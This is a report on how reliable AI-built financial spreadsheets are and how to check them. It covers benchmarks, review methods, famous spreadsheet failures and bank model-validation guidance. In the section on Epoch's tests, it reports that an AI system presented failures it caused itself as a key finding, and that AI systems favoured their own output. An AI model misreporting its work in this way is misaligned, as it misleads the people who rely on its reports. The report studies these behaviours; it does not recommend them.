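It isn't clear that people do better. In the audit of 25 working spreadsheets, 44% contained an error that changed a number. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because the agents' workbooks were first drafts, while people were already relying on the audited spreadsheets.

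AI systems also make many mistakes when they answer questions about existing workbooks. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests AI systems on 70 requests from professionals, each with a complete workbook or data file. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 38.3% of its attempts fully correct. The median for 20 AI systems and settings was 19.3%.

Those scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose and marked the tasks. The professionals started from work in which AI systems had already failed them, and an answer passed only if it met all of about 11 criteria. A system that met each of 11 unrelated criteria 92% of the time would pass only 40% of its attempts. Someone who wanted most of the answer and was happy to finish it by hand would find these systems more useful than their scores suggest.

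AI systems score much higher on other benchmarks. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on tasks in investment banking, law and consulting that would take a professional several hours. Mercor and Surge AI, which made GDP.xlsx, each report results on their own benchmark.

Scores can vary just as much within one benchmark. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), the best three AI systems of last winter answered about 90% of simple lookups correctly but just over 30% of complex calculations. Newer systems should do better at both. Even so, trying out a system on a few easy questions may not show whether it can be trusted with a valuation.

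### A research group tests AI on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six AI systems on its own work and graded the results by the standard it sets for employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the systems met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude systems did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data center. The systems tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings.

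Epoch had run an earlier round in October. Each system got 11 tasks, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leading systems scored 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a person would have to reject or revise every piece of work with that score, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the job is done.

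In one of the October mistakes, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI systems but set their output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the systems could do. A reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would have missed the mistake, because the 22% figure was accurate.

AI systems did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. These tests were small, covered one organisation's work and included no financial models, but the graders knew what good work looked like.

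### Mistakes that don't show

Most mistakes in AI-built financial models come from misreading the task or from poor professional judgement. Among the strongest agents that Poeltl and colleagues tested, these problems accounted for 85% of the wrong results, while errors in building or delivering the workbook accounted for 13%.

Students make similar mistakes. Most errors in the spreadsheets that students built and inspected came from a faulty plan, and the inspectors missed more than half of those. If most errors in AI-built models are also of this type, a reader who checks the models cell by cell will miss many of them.

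How easily a checker can see a mistake depends on whether it is a wrong input, a wrong formula, an unstated assumption or a missing part.

A wrong input looks like any other number, so only someone who checks it against the source will notice it. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) describes an AI system that replaced a company's missing earnings with zero and then used the zero in its calculations. Some of the GDP.xlsx workbooks have projections next to confirmed figures, or a tab labeled with the wrong year, which makes it easy to copy a real number from the wrong place.

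People who know what a formula should do can spot a wrong one. An agent in the earlier *MBABench* (2026) had to calculate overheads as a share of revenue. It typed the ratio, 0.26, into the formula instead of linking to the table of assumptions. The result was right, but if someone later changed the ratio in the table, the overheads would stay the same.

Other wrong formulas are harder to spot. One MBABench-2.0 task required the value of a company on 20 July 2027. Excel's standard function for this calculation would give the value on 31 December 2026. An agent that didn't adjust for the 201 days in between would still get a reasonable-looking number, but at a discount rate of 10% it would be about 5% too low.

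Unstated assumptions are often invisible because the formulas implement them correctly. In Poeltl and colleagues' tests, one agent had to model a company that paid its staff every two weeks, but its model paid everyone a full month's salary twice a month. Another agent compared actual gross profit with the budget, but only one of the two figures included other operating income. Sometimes the mistaken assumption is in the request itself. In 14 of the 70 GDP.xlsx tasks, the request contained a wrong figure or part of it couldn't be answered from the file, and a good response had to point this out.

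Missing parts are hard to spot for a different reason, which is that they leave nothing in the answer to check. In one GDP.xlsx task, an AI system had to list certain tenancies from a rent workbook. It left out three that qualified only because the tenant could end the lease early. Those were on a separate tab, and a filter hid one of them. Someone could check every row of the answer against the workbook and find no errors.

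In the earlier MBABench, the AI system often left parts of the hardest models unfinished. On slightly easier tasks, it usually completed the structure but made errors in the calculations. These errors are harder to notice than a blank section, because the workbook looks finished.

### Why people struggle to check a draft

Someone checking a finished payroll forecast can easily read past the line on how often the company pays its staff, which anyone building the forecast by hand would have to find out. In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, explains that people usually know when something they are making is good enough, but checkers have no obvious point at which to stop because they don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look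 like.

People who only read an analysis also have less in memory to check it against. Feigh cites an analysis of 86 studies that found people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. Other research shows that people are more likely to believe material that is easy to read. AI drafts tend to be fluent and tidy whether or not they are right, so a checker can't use sloppy presentation as a clue to errors, as they might with a colleague's rushed spreadsheet.

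Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept what an automated system produces. Having the AI system explain itself seems unlikely to overcome it. In the research that Feigh describes, simple explanations did not stop people from relying too much on AI, and seeing an AI system's reasoning helped people catch its mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. People also tend to see an AI system as either capable or incapable, so someone who has seen one copy 140 sets of figures correctly may trust it to value a company.

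Reviewers may also fail to fix the mistakes they find. Feigh reports that the more work a correction takes, the less likely people are to make it. In Lijo's equations, reviewers are assumed to repair every defect they find. If they left one in ten of those defects unrepaired in the financial model example, with 30% of drafts defective, about 4% of the finished models would contain a defect instead of 1%. More checking would barely lower that share.

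Checking can also feel like wasted time when a careful reviewer finds no errors. According to Feigh, people may gradually become less vigilant when automation usually performs well. She argues that companies that hold workers responsible for AI-assisted work should also give them the time, training and authority to check it.

Much of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks that are very different from financial modeling, and some of it is decades older than today's AI systems.

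One clear advantage people have over AI systems is that they know things that aren't in the file. Garre and colleagues note that people who use a workbook every day know which tab is out of date, which figure the finance team trusts and what a label such as "ready" means. An AI system has to work this out from the file, where the information is rarely all in one place. The person who asked for the payroll forecast would probably notice, without reading any formulas, that the wage bill was twice its usual size.

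### AI reviewers do what their instructions imply

An AI reviewer can compare every figure in a draft with its source. Lijo tested how well this works in 540 sessions with briefs based on company filings. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. Lijo planted a wrong figure in some drafts, such as a number from an earlier quarter or another company.

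The reviewer caught every planted error when it had all nine lookups and 48% when it had three. With one lookup it caught 32%, about twice as many as it would have caught by choosing the line at random. It was best at noticing when a figure belonged to another company in the brief, because the same number then appeared twice. Averaged over different numbers of lookups, it caught 89% of those errors but only 44% to 67% of each other type.

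When the reviewer could choose how much to check, it relied on the error rate given in its instructions. The instructions also counted each lookup as three minutes and each error left in the finished brief as ten hours, so checking the whole brief was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. In one part of the experiment, 30% were wrong. No errors remained in the finished briefs when the instructions gave that rate. When the instructions gave a rate of 3% instead, the reviewer skipped checking in 29 of 40 cases, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure.

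The misinformed reviewer saved about 21 minutes per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work, based on the times in its instructions. Skipping the check would have been the right choice if the 3% figure had been true, so the reviewer wasn't being careless. It corrected every error exposed by a line it looked up, so all of the harm came from lines it didn't look up.

In another version, Lijo also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Overall, 17.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Lijo cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues on AI code review, in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's ability to find problems but warning about it did not. It is therefore safer to leave the drafter's reputation out of the instructions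 and require a lookup for every figure.

Even a thorough review can waste time if the drafts are already correct. Lijo compared 20 briefs that Haiku wrote and Sonnet reviewed with 20 that Sonnet wrote alone, and all 40 were correct. Sonnet checked every line of Haiku's drafts and had nothing to correct, but the two-step process cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as using Sonnet alone. At these stakes, about 67 clean drafts would have justified dropping the review, and Lijo had 140.

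The experiment used one reviewer and a task in which every figure had a single correct source. Many mistakes in financial models can't be caught by checking a figure against one source. For example, a reviewer can't use a company filing to check whether two versions of gross profit are comparable if the filing doesn't contain the budget.

### AI judges that accept too much

Reviewers find it harder to decide whether a whole piece of work is good enough. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, people judge whether a client would accept an AI system's work. Most of the projects are in fields such as design, video and architecture, but some involve data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace the human judges with an AI judge.

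The researchers adjusted the judge until it accepted about as much work from older AI systems as people did. They then tried it on two newer systems.

| AI system that did the work | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older systems | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People would therefore have rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, and at least 56% of the Opus 4.8 ones. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this. The Center for AI Safety thinks AI judges fail because they are bad at using the same programs as the AI systems they grade.

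An AI system can read a spreadsheet's formulas much more easily than it can operate 3D software, so AI judges of financial models may be less generous. But in the experiment, the judge's standard was right only for the older systems, presumably because the newer systems' work looked better than it was. The same problem applies to spreadsheets, so a team that tunes an AI reviewer on its current drafts would have to test the reviewer again whenever it changes the system that writes them.

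The judge did rank the AI systems in nearly the right order, so an AI reviewer is more useful for choosing the better of two drafts than for deciding whether that draft is good enough.

AI judges are more dependable when an expert has already written down what to look for. In the GDP.xlsx test, an AI judge graded every answer against a list of specific criteria, such as the names of the items that had to appear. Poeltl and colleagues used an AI judge to check most of their rules of good practice, but they used a program to compare the final figures with known answers. An analyst with a new model has no known answers, but can still ask narrower questions than "is this forecast right?", such as whether every cost in last year's accounts appears in the model.

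Without that kind of help, AI systems have been weak at finding errors in other people's workbooks. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) included tasks that required AI systems to find and fix mistakes such as double counting and mismatched units, and it identified diagnosing and correcting errors as a major weakness. The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.6, got 34.89% of all tasks right, but several generations of Claude have since replaced it.

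### When two AI systems make the same mistake

A second AI system is most useful as a checker if it makes different mistakes from the first. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often AI systems make the same spreadsheet errors. In FinSheet-Bench, all ten setups got worse as the calculations became more complex. This suggests that the same things are hard for all of them, but not that they give the same wrong answers.

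Suppose two AI systems build the same model separately, and each gets it wrong 20% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would rarely arrive at the same wrong number, so an analyst could be fairly confident whenever they agreed. But if half of each system's mistakes came from both misreading a sentence in the request in the same way, they would agree on a wrong answer 10% of the time and on the right one about 71% of the time. About 12% of the results they agreed on would be wrong, so building the whole model a second time would have reduced the error rate only from 20% to 12%.

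When a sentence is ambiguous, asking the person who wrote it would help, but switching to another company's AI system would not. A second system is more likely to catch a misreading of a clear instruction, because it reads the instruction independently and may get it right.

Asking the same AI system to check its own work is probably even less effective. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* found that AI systems told to fix an error often produced a confident revision that still contained it. Hong reports that the AI systems in Epoch's November test also preferred their own output to better work by people. An analyst who asks an AI system to choose between its own forecast and a colleague's should expect some bias toward its own.

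Self-review can still be worthwhile. The Center for AI Safety found that AI systems did better freelance work when a separate critic agent opened the files, compared them with the client's brief and sent the work back for revision. The critic could help by finding only some of the faults, but a reviewer with the final say must also notice when faults remain.

### What automatic tests can prove

A reconciliation can find some mistakes without anyone's judgement. It compares two figures that should agree, such as the total of a list and the same total from the company's accounts. A formula in the workbook can repeat the comparison whenever someone changes a number.

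Automatic tests are most useful where there are too many cells to read. One MBABench-2.0 task required a company's profit, balance sheet and cash flow for each of 3,653 days. If a $100 expense is missing from the cash flow on one day, the cash balance is wrong on every later day. A test that checks whether the three statements agree would catch this immediately.

The same task contained a circular calculation, because the company's value depended on the discount rate, which in turn depended on the company's value. An agent could guess a value of $60 million, calculate a discount rate from it and arrive at a value of $80 million. If it stopped there, the two values would contradict each other, and a test comparing them would fail. To pass, the agent would have to repeat the calculation until they matched.

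A passing test, however, proves only that the two figures it compares agree. Suppose a cost of $100 a day comes to $36,500 a year, and the AI system divides this evenly between the months. Each month gets $3,041.67, when January should have $3,100 and February $2,800. The months still add up to $36,500, so a test that compares their total with the annual figure passes. Only a comparison with the daily figures would reveal the mistake.

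Tests of this kind would also miss the doubled salaries, because the extra pay reduces profit and cash by the same amount and the statements still balance. Comparing the wage bill with last year's would catch the error, because last year's figure comes from outside the model. A separate figure can also reveal omissions. Counting pupils before and after matching the names would have exposed the missing Cumbrian pupils in the schools forecast, but there was no separate count of qualifying tenancies to compare with the list from the rent workbook.

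Checks can be wrong too, especially when an AI system writes them. Poeltl and colleagues found workbooks in which the sheet of checks displayed "OK" although checks had failed. A quick way to test a check is to enter an obviously wrong number and see whether the warning appears. That won't expose a check based on the same misreading as the model, such as one confirming that everybody receives two full salaries a month.

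### Which checker for which mistake

None of these studies compared people, AI reviewers and automatic tests on the same AI-built workbooks, so how to divide the checking among the three is partly a matter of judgement.

| Mistake | Can a reader see it? | Most useful checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input | Only next to the source | An AI reviewer that must look up every figure |
| Wrong formula | Yes, if they know what it should do | Automatic tests, then a person or AI system that reads the formulas |
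| Unstated assumption | Rarely | Someone who knows the business and what the request meant |
| Missing part | Only if the gap is obvious | A list from outside the model, or someone who knows what belongs there |

The first two kinds of checking are quick enough to do on almost every model. But if the causes that Poeltl and colleagues found are typical, eliminating every mistake in building and delivering workbooks would remove only about 13% of the wrong results. A person who knows the business should therefore spend less time rereading formulas and more time asking what the AI system assumed and left out.

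## What went wrong in well-documented model failures?

Audits and laboratory studies can count the errors in a model, but they rarely show how an error affected the decision that relied on it. Investigators sometimes trace that effect when a failure was expensive or embarrassing enough. Five failures between 2007 and 2020 are documented well enough to show what the mistake was, how it was found and which check would have caught it.

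### A formula that halved the risk

In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Other traders called the man behind the largest positions the London Whale. The bank limited such bets using value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. If a portfolio's 95% value-at-risk is $100 million, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 20.

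The office wanted a new value-at-risk model for this portfolio and had a mathematician in London build one. The bank's own task force found that the model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets and that someone had to copy figures from one to the next by hand (quoted in Kwak, 2013, *The Importance of Excel*).

One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. The sum is always twice the average, so every change appeared half as large as it should have. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, appeared as 4.8% (10/210) instead of 9.5% (10/105). The task force thought this had probably halved the estimate of volatility and so lowered the value-at-risk. If value-at-risk is proportional to volatility, traders could then hold twice as much before reaching their limit.

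When the bank's Model Review Group examined the model, it objected to the manual copying and to a flaw in how the model priced instruments that rarely traded. Their prices stayed the same from day to day, which made them look safer than they were. The group approved the model anyway, but said the office should automate the spreadsheets and fix the pricing. After the losses, the group discovered that nobody had automated the spreadsheets, and it found the wrong formula only then. Thorne and Collins add that the bank had approved the model under pressure and given it too few resources.

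US regulators had already issued guidance on model risk in April 2011, before JPMorgan used the model from January to May 2012.

Working out a single rate change by hand would have exposed the error within minutes. Running the old and new models side by side would have shown a fall in estimated risk, but the people who would have had to explain it were happy with the lower number. Kwak points out that if the error had doubled the estimate instead, traders would have hit their limits and the bank's experts would have looked for the reason. The low total in the English schools forecast went unnoticed in much the same way.

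We can't tell how much of the $6 billion loss the formula caused. Traders chose the positions and managers let them grow, and a simple cap on position size would have worked regardless of the value-at-risk model's output. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), the bank replaced the office's senior managers and halved its chief executive's pay to $11.5 million. Its board also accepted a recommendation that its risk committee get more systematic reports on model approvals. JPMorgan still made a record profit in the year of the loss.

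### Five missing countries

Few people outside JPMorgan relied on its spreadsheet, but politicians in several countries cited the results of one by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. In a 2010 paper, they grouped advanced economies by public debt and averaged each group's growth. They reported that economies with debt above 90% of GDP shrank by an average of 0.1% a year. The paper appeared in a conference issue of a leading journal, which did not put such papers through ordinary peer review. LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth, and austerity*, by one of the paper's critics, lists the British chancellor George Osborne and the European commissioner Olli Rehn among those who cited it.

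Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, repeatedly tried and failed to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's results. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) quotes his professor, Robert Pollin, who at first assumed Herndon must be wrong and spent about a month pushing him to prove otherwise. Herndon then asked Reinhart and Rogoff for their spreadsheet, and they sent it in April 2013, three years after publication.

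In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (2013), Herndon, Ash and Pollin calculated average growth of 2.2% for the high-debt group, compared with the −0.1% that Reinhart and Rogoff had reported. They attributed the difference to Reinhart and Rogoff's coding errors, omitted data and weighting of countries.

"Growth in a Time of Debt" calculated average growth in high-debt countries with an Excel range that ended five rows too early, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. This error lowered the average by only about 0.3 percentage points. Nearly all of the remaining two-point gap between the published and recalculated averages came from debatable choices about data and weighting.

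The choice of weights mattered a lot because some countries had high debt for much longer than others. Britain had 19 such years, with average growth of 2.4%. For New Zealand, the spreadsheet included only one, 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country equal weight, which makes the average for these two countries −2.6%. Giving each year equal weight makes it 1.9%.

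Weighting countries equally has some justification, because years in the same country are not independent evidence, and without some adjustment a country with a long spell of high debt would dominate the result. But the method gave one bad year in New Zealand as much influence as 19 years in Britain. Leaving out New Zealand's other high-debt years, in the late 1940s, made this worse.

Reinhart and Rogoff conceded some errors but replied that a substantial negative correlation between debt and growth remained after correcting them. Supply Side Liberal's *After Crunching Reinhart and Rogoff's Data* calls this a fair description of what Herndon and his colleagues had found, but adds that the correlation doesn't establish that debt slows growth. Low growth also causes debt, because tax revenue falls and spending rises in a recession. The article's own analysis of the data found no evidence that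 high debt reduces growth. Pollin (2014) defended the critique in *Response to Charges Concerning the Herndon/Ash/Pollin Replication*.

Comparing the formula's range with the list of 20 countries would have caught the Excel error, but fixing it would have closed only about an eighth of the gap. Catching the rest required validation, such as calculating the average both ways and asking why the answers were so far apart. Nobody can calculate the cost of this failure, because governments that wanted to cut spending might have done so without the paper.

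### The rail franchise that collapsed

Poor judgement and a spreadsheet error also combined in Britain's competition to run trains on the West Coast Main Line. The Department for Transport chose FirstGroup over Virgin in August 2012 and cancelled the competition on 3 October. The transport secretary commissioned *The Laidlaw Inquiry* (Laidlaw, 2012) to investigate what had gone wrong. The inquiry was critical but not fully independent, because Sam Laidlaw was a non-executive member of the department's board.

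A rail operator depends on ticket sales, which fall in a recession. Mills & Reeve's *West Coast* (2013) explains that the department therefore wanted each bidder's parent company to provide a loan as a safety margin. The parent company would lose this money if the operator walked away from the franchise. Officials used a spreadsheet called the GDP Resilience Model to help set the size of the loan.

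The spreadsheet's results were in 2010 prices, but officials treated them as ordinary cash amounts. Because the franchise was due to last well into the 2020s, this made the required loans look far too small. At 3% inflation, £100 million in 2010 prices is about £156 million 15 years later.

Correct arithmetic would not have made the competition fair, because officials did not follow the spreadsheet anyway. According to Mondaq's *InterCity West Coast Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry*, the sums they asked of the two leading bidders were inconsistent with the department's models and reflected officials' view of the right amount. The department had not shown its models to the bidders, who could not reliably predict what it would ask for. Local Government Lawyer reports Laidlaw's finding that the department knew this process lacked transparency and went ahead despite the risk of a legal challenge.

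Virgin brought the challenge, and officials discovered the errors while preparing to defend the decision in court. The National Audit Office blamed unclear responsibilities, stretched resources and inadequate quality assurance in *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012). According to UK Parliament's *Cancellation of InterCity West Coast franchise competition report published*, a committee of MPs demanded to know why ministers and senior officials had received misleading accounts of how the department set the loans. The direct cost to taxpayers was at least £50 million, mostly to refund bidders' spending on their bids.

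Stating the price year next to each result might have prevented the spreadsheet error. Showing the model to both bidders would have been a stronger check, because they had a lot of money at stake and so had good reason to look for mistakes. It would also have made it harder for officials to depart from the results without explaining why.

The failure changed how the British government handles models. The Treasury's most senior official, Nicholas Macpherson, reviewed modelling across departments, and the Government Analysis Function traces the first AQuA Book to a working group set up after that review. The book came out in 2015, and the current edition replaced it in July 2025. *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (Government Actuary's Department, 2025), by an actuary who worked on the update, describes the book's aims as high-quality analysis and openness about assumptions and uncertainty, both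 of which were missing from the rail competition.

The schools forecast went wrong eight years after the handbook's first edition, so a handbook isn't enough to prevent every such failure. It is impossible to tell whether the handbook has made them rarer, because nobody counts the ones it prevented.

### An error that managers kept secret

After officials at the Department for Transport found their mistakes, the government admitted them and cancelled the competition. At AXA Rosenberg, a Californian investment firm that used a quantitative model to choose shares for clients, a senior official told staff to keep quiet.

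In April 2007 the firm introduced an error into the model's code. Some parts of the program that estimated risk produced decimals and others percentages, and the code that combined them did not convert them properly. Without conversion, a 5% risk recorded as 0.05 is treated as a hundred times smaller than one recorded as 5. As a result, the program that chose the shares gave far too little weight to some important risks. PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Charges AXA Rosenberg Units with Securities Fraud* describes the error as disabling one of the model's key components for managing risk.

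Senior managers learned of the error in June 2009, 26 months after it was introduced. According to InvestmentNews' *Axa pays $240M to settle claim it hid flaw in quant model*, one of them declined to fix it and told others not to talk about it. The firm initially blamed the model's poor performance on other causes. Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011) reports that the error remained in the code for another five months and that clients did not learn of it until 15 April 2010.

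By then the firm had little choice. Barr Rosenberg, who created the model, told government examiners about the error in March 2010 after learning they were coming, according to InvestmentNews' *Barr Rosenberg barred from securities biz for life*. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, found that the error affected more than 600 client portfolios and caused about $217 million in losses.

The firm repaid the $217 million, paid a $25 million penalty, and later settled an investor lawsuit for $65 million. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry. These payments total almost $310 million, but the lost business may have cost more. The assets the firm managed fell from about $70 billion at the end of 2009 to $29 billion in June 2011, partly because clients left over the error.

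A test with a known answer, such as doubling one of the risks and checking whether the model bought fewer of the affected shares, would have caught the mistake in 2007. From June 2009, however, the firm needed somebody with the authority to correct the code and tell clients despite the objections of the model's creator, and further checking was no longer necessary.

### The rows that did not fit

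In autumn 2020, some positive COVID-19 tests in England were missing from the daily case count because the data didn't fit into a file. Public Health England collected the results from laboratories and loaded them into the system that produced the count. Its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) reports that 15,841 cases were left out of the counts for 25 September to 2 October.

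FlowingData's *Excel spreadsheet limit leads to 16,000 Covid-19 cases left off daily count* (2020) quotes the Guardian's explanation of how the cases were lost. A laboratory sent its results as a plain text file, which can be any length, and staff at the health agency loaded it into Excel. A modern Excel sheet holds 1,048,576 rows, but the older format that the agency may have been using holds only 65,536. Excel dropped any rows beyond the limit. The agency confirmed that some files had exceeded a maximum size, but not which limit they had hit.

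Staff noticed the problem overnight on 2 October and solved it by splitting the data into smaller files, as The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases* describes. People who tested positive had received their results on time, but contact tracers started up to a week late on thousands of cases. Ideally, they reached an infected person's contacts within 48 hours. Most of the missing cases were from the few days before the discovery, when infections were rising, so the published figures made the epidemic look milder than it was.

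Comparing the number of rows in each laboratory's file with the number loaded would have revealed the loss on the first day. That check required no knowledge of epidemics or formulas.

### Why famous failures can't give a failure rate

These cases are famous for their large consequences, which even a small error can cause. Thorne and Collins, who collected public spreadsheet failures, conclude that the consequences usually depend more on the importance of the spreadsheet than on the size of the mistake. In 2024, one wrong date cost Norway's sovereign wealth fund about $92 million, less than 0.01% of its $1.5 trillion. A much smaller arithmetic error, of £5.2 million, contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, a British drinks company that was already in trouble.

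Such a collection can't show how often models fail, because it leaves out errors that someone caught in time and errors that nobody noticed, and nobody has counted the spreadsheets that worked. The rise from 27 incidents in 2015–2019 to 42 in 2020–2026 also means little, because Thorne and Collins searched systematically for recent cases and added 28 from mid-2024 onwards to an older archive.

Errors that benefit the wrong person may be easier to catch than Kwak's argument suggests, if that person is honest. A shifted row in an Excel file led the state of California to pay Sutter County about $105 million for education in 2026, when the county was due only $25 million. The county noticed the extra $80 million and returned it. The case became public because the sum was so large, and an office that received an extra $800 might never have noticed.

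The public record is even less informative about AI-built models. Thorne and Collins sort failures by what went wrong, such as a formula error or a data-entry slip, and none of their 12 categories covers who or what wrote the formula. An investigator who finds a wrong cell range in a workbook may be unable to tell whether a person or an AI system entered it.

The mistakes at AXA Rosenberg and in the debt study each took about three years to become public, and AXA Rosenberg might have kept quiet for longer if examiners had not been coming. At that pace, a serious error in a workbook that an AI system built this year might not become public until 2029. A company that finds such an error in its own work usually has no duty to publish it, and admitting that nobody had checked the AI system's draft would be embarrassing. A short list of public failures would therefore be weak evidence that AI-built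 models are safe. Concluding from a long list that they are unsafe would also require an estimate of how many are in use.

The cases are more useful as a guide to what to check. Four of the five errors would have shown up if someone had counted the items going in and out or compared the units of two numbers, and one calculation by hand would have revealed the fifth. Each check looks obvious now partly because we know where the error was, and a reviewer in 2012 would have had hundreds of formulas to choose from. But counts and units are worth checking in almost any model, so a reviewer doesn't need to guess where the error is. These checks would have done nothing about the choice of weights in the debt study, the unexplained loans or the secrecy at AXA Rosenberg.

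| Case | Error | Missing check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, 2012 | Divided by a sum instead of an average | One change worked out by hand; follow-up on the conditions of approval | Part of a loss of about $6 billion |
| Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010–2013 | Range left out five countries; disputed data and weights | Range compared with the list of countries; average calculated both ways | Misleading evidence in budget debates; no price possible |
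| West Coast franchise, 2012 | 2010 prices treated as cash amounts; loans set without following the model | Price year stated next to results; model shown to bidders | At least £50 million |
| AXA Rosenberg, 2007–2010 | Decimals and percentages mixed | Test with a known answer; someone able to overrule the model's creator | $217 million in client losses, plus penalties, a settlement and lost business |
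| COVID-19 cases in England, 2020 | Rows beyond a size limit dropped | Rows received compared with rows loaded | 15,841 cases reported late and contact tracing delayed |

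## How do banks validate their models, and what does it cost?

JPMorgan's specialists examined models before traders could use them, but they missed the wrong formula. Large banks have employed such specialists for many years under guidance from their regulators, and probably have more experience checking quantitative models than any other kind of organisation.

From April 2011, US banks followed model risk guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, replaced it with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the changes to fifteen years of supervisory experience, feedback from banks and advances in modelling.

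An invented example shows how the parts of the guidance fit together. A bank with $60 billion in assets has lent $2 billion to people buying cars. It expects borrowers to default on 6% of this money, and to lose half of the defaulted amount after selling the cars. Its expected loss is then

$2 billion × 6% × 50% = $60 million

The bank sets aside $60 million and uses the same estimate to set its interest rates. The 6% comes from a statistical model that predicts defaults from borrowers' credit scores and an unemployment forecast.

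### What counts as a model

The model that produces the 6% meets the definition in SR 26-2 because it is complex and applies statistical theory. The multiplication that turns 6% into $60 million is simple arithmetic, which the definition excludes. A sensible bank would check both, since an error in the multiplication could do just as much damage.

Whether a spreadsheet is excluded depends on what it calculates. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model ran on spreadsheets but applied a statistical theory of risk, so it would count as a model. The English schools forecast was simple arithmetic, so a similar calculation at a US bank would probably fall outside the definition, even if a lot of money depended on it. The definition also excludes software that follows fixed rules, unless the rules are based on a statistical, economic or financial theory.

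In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC warned that spreadsheets and similar home-made tools were "particularly prone to model risk". Nothing in the evidence on spreadsheet errors suggests that this has changed. The agencies still expect banks to apply suitable controls to tools outside the definition of a model, but they let each bank choose the controls.

### Deciding how much checking a model deserves

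Under SR 26-2, a bank first considers a model's inherent risk, which is higher when the model is complex, relies on many important assumptions or uses weak data. The car-loan model has a fairly high inherent risk because it relies on a forecast of unemployment. If the bank built the model on data from years when few people lost their jobs, the data will also contain little evidence about recessions.

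The bank then judges the model's materiality, or how much depends on it, by looking at exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, and banks can often measure it by the size of the portfolio, here $2 billion. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies generally consider a model riskier if a bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. The car-loan model is material in both exposure and purpose.

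For a less important model, such as one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch on a Tuesday, it may be enough for the bank to list it, monitor its performance and watch for any change that would make it more important. If the bank later used the same model to decide which branches to close, it would have to reconsider whether those steps were enough.

Banks should also consider risks that several models share. If the models for car loans, credit cards and mortgages all use the same unemployment forecast, a forecast that is too low will make all three too optimistic. When each model is validated separately, the validators could all find the forecast reasonable without anyone adding up the combined effect if it were wrong.

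### Who gets to object

Regulators use the term "effective challenge" to mean critical review of a model. SR 26-2 lists three requirements for the reviewers: expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get the model changed.

A validator of the car-loan model might notice that the developers left out the last recession. Including it would raise the expected default rate from 6% to 8% and the expected loss to $80 million. The head of car lending would then have to report $20 million less profit, and might argue that the recession was unusual. A junior validator who reports to the head of car lending is unlikely to win that argument, even with good statistics.

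The Federal Reserve and the OCC had warned banks in 2011 that a model's users are less likely to question results that benefit them, as happened at JPMorgan a year later. They also advised banks to fix a model's significant deficiencies before using it, or to use it only under very tight constraints until then.

### Three ways to test a credit-loss model

SR 26-2 divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. A bank normally starts validating a model before first using it. If it can't wait, it should tell users about the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use.

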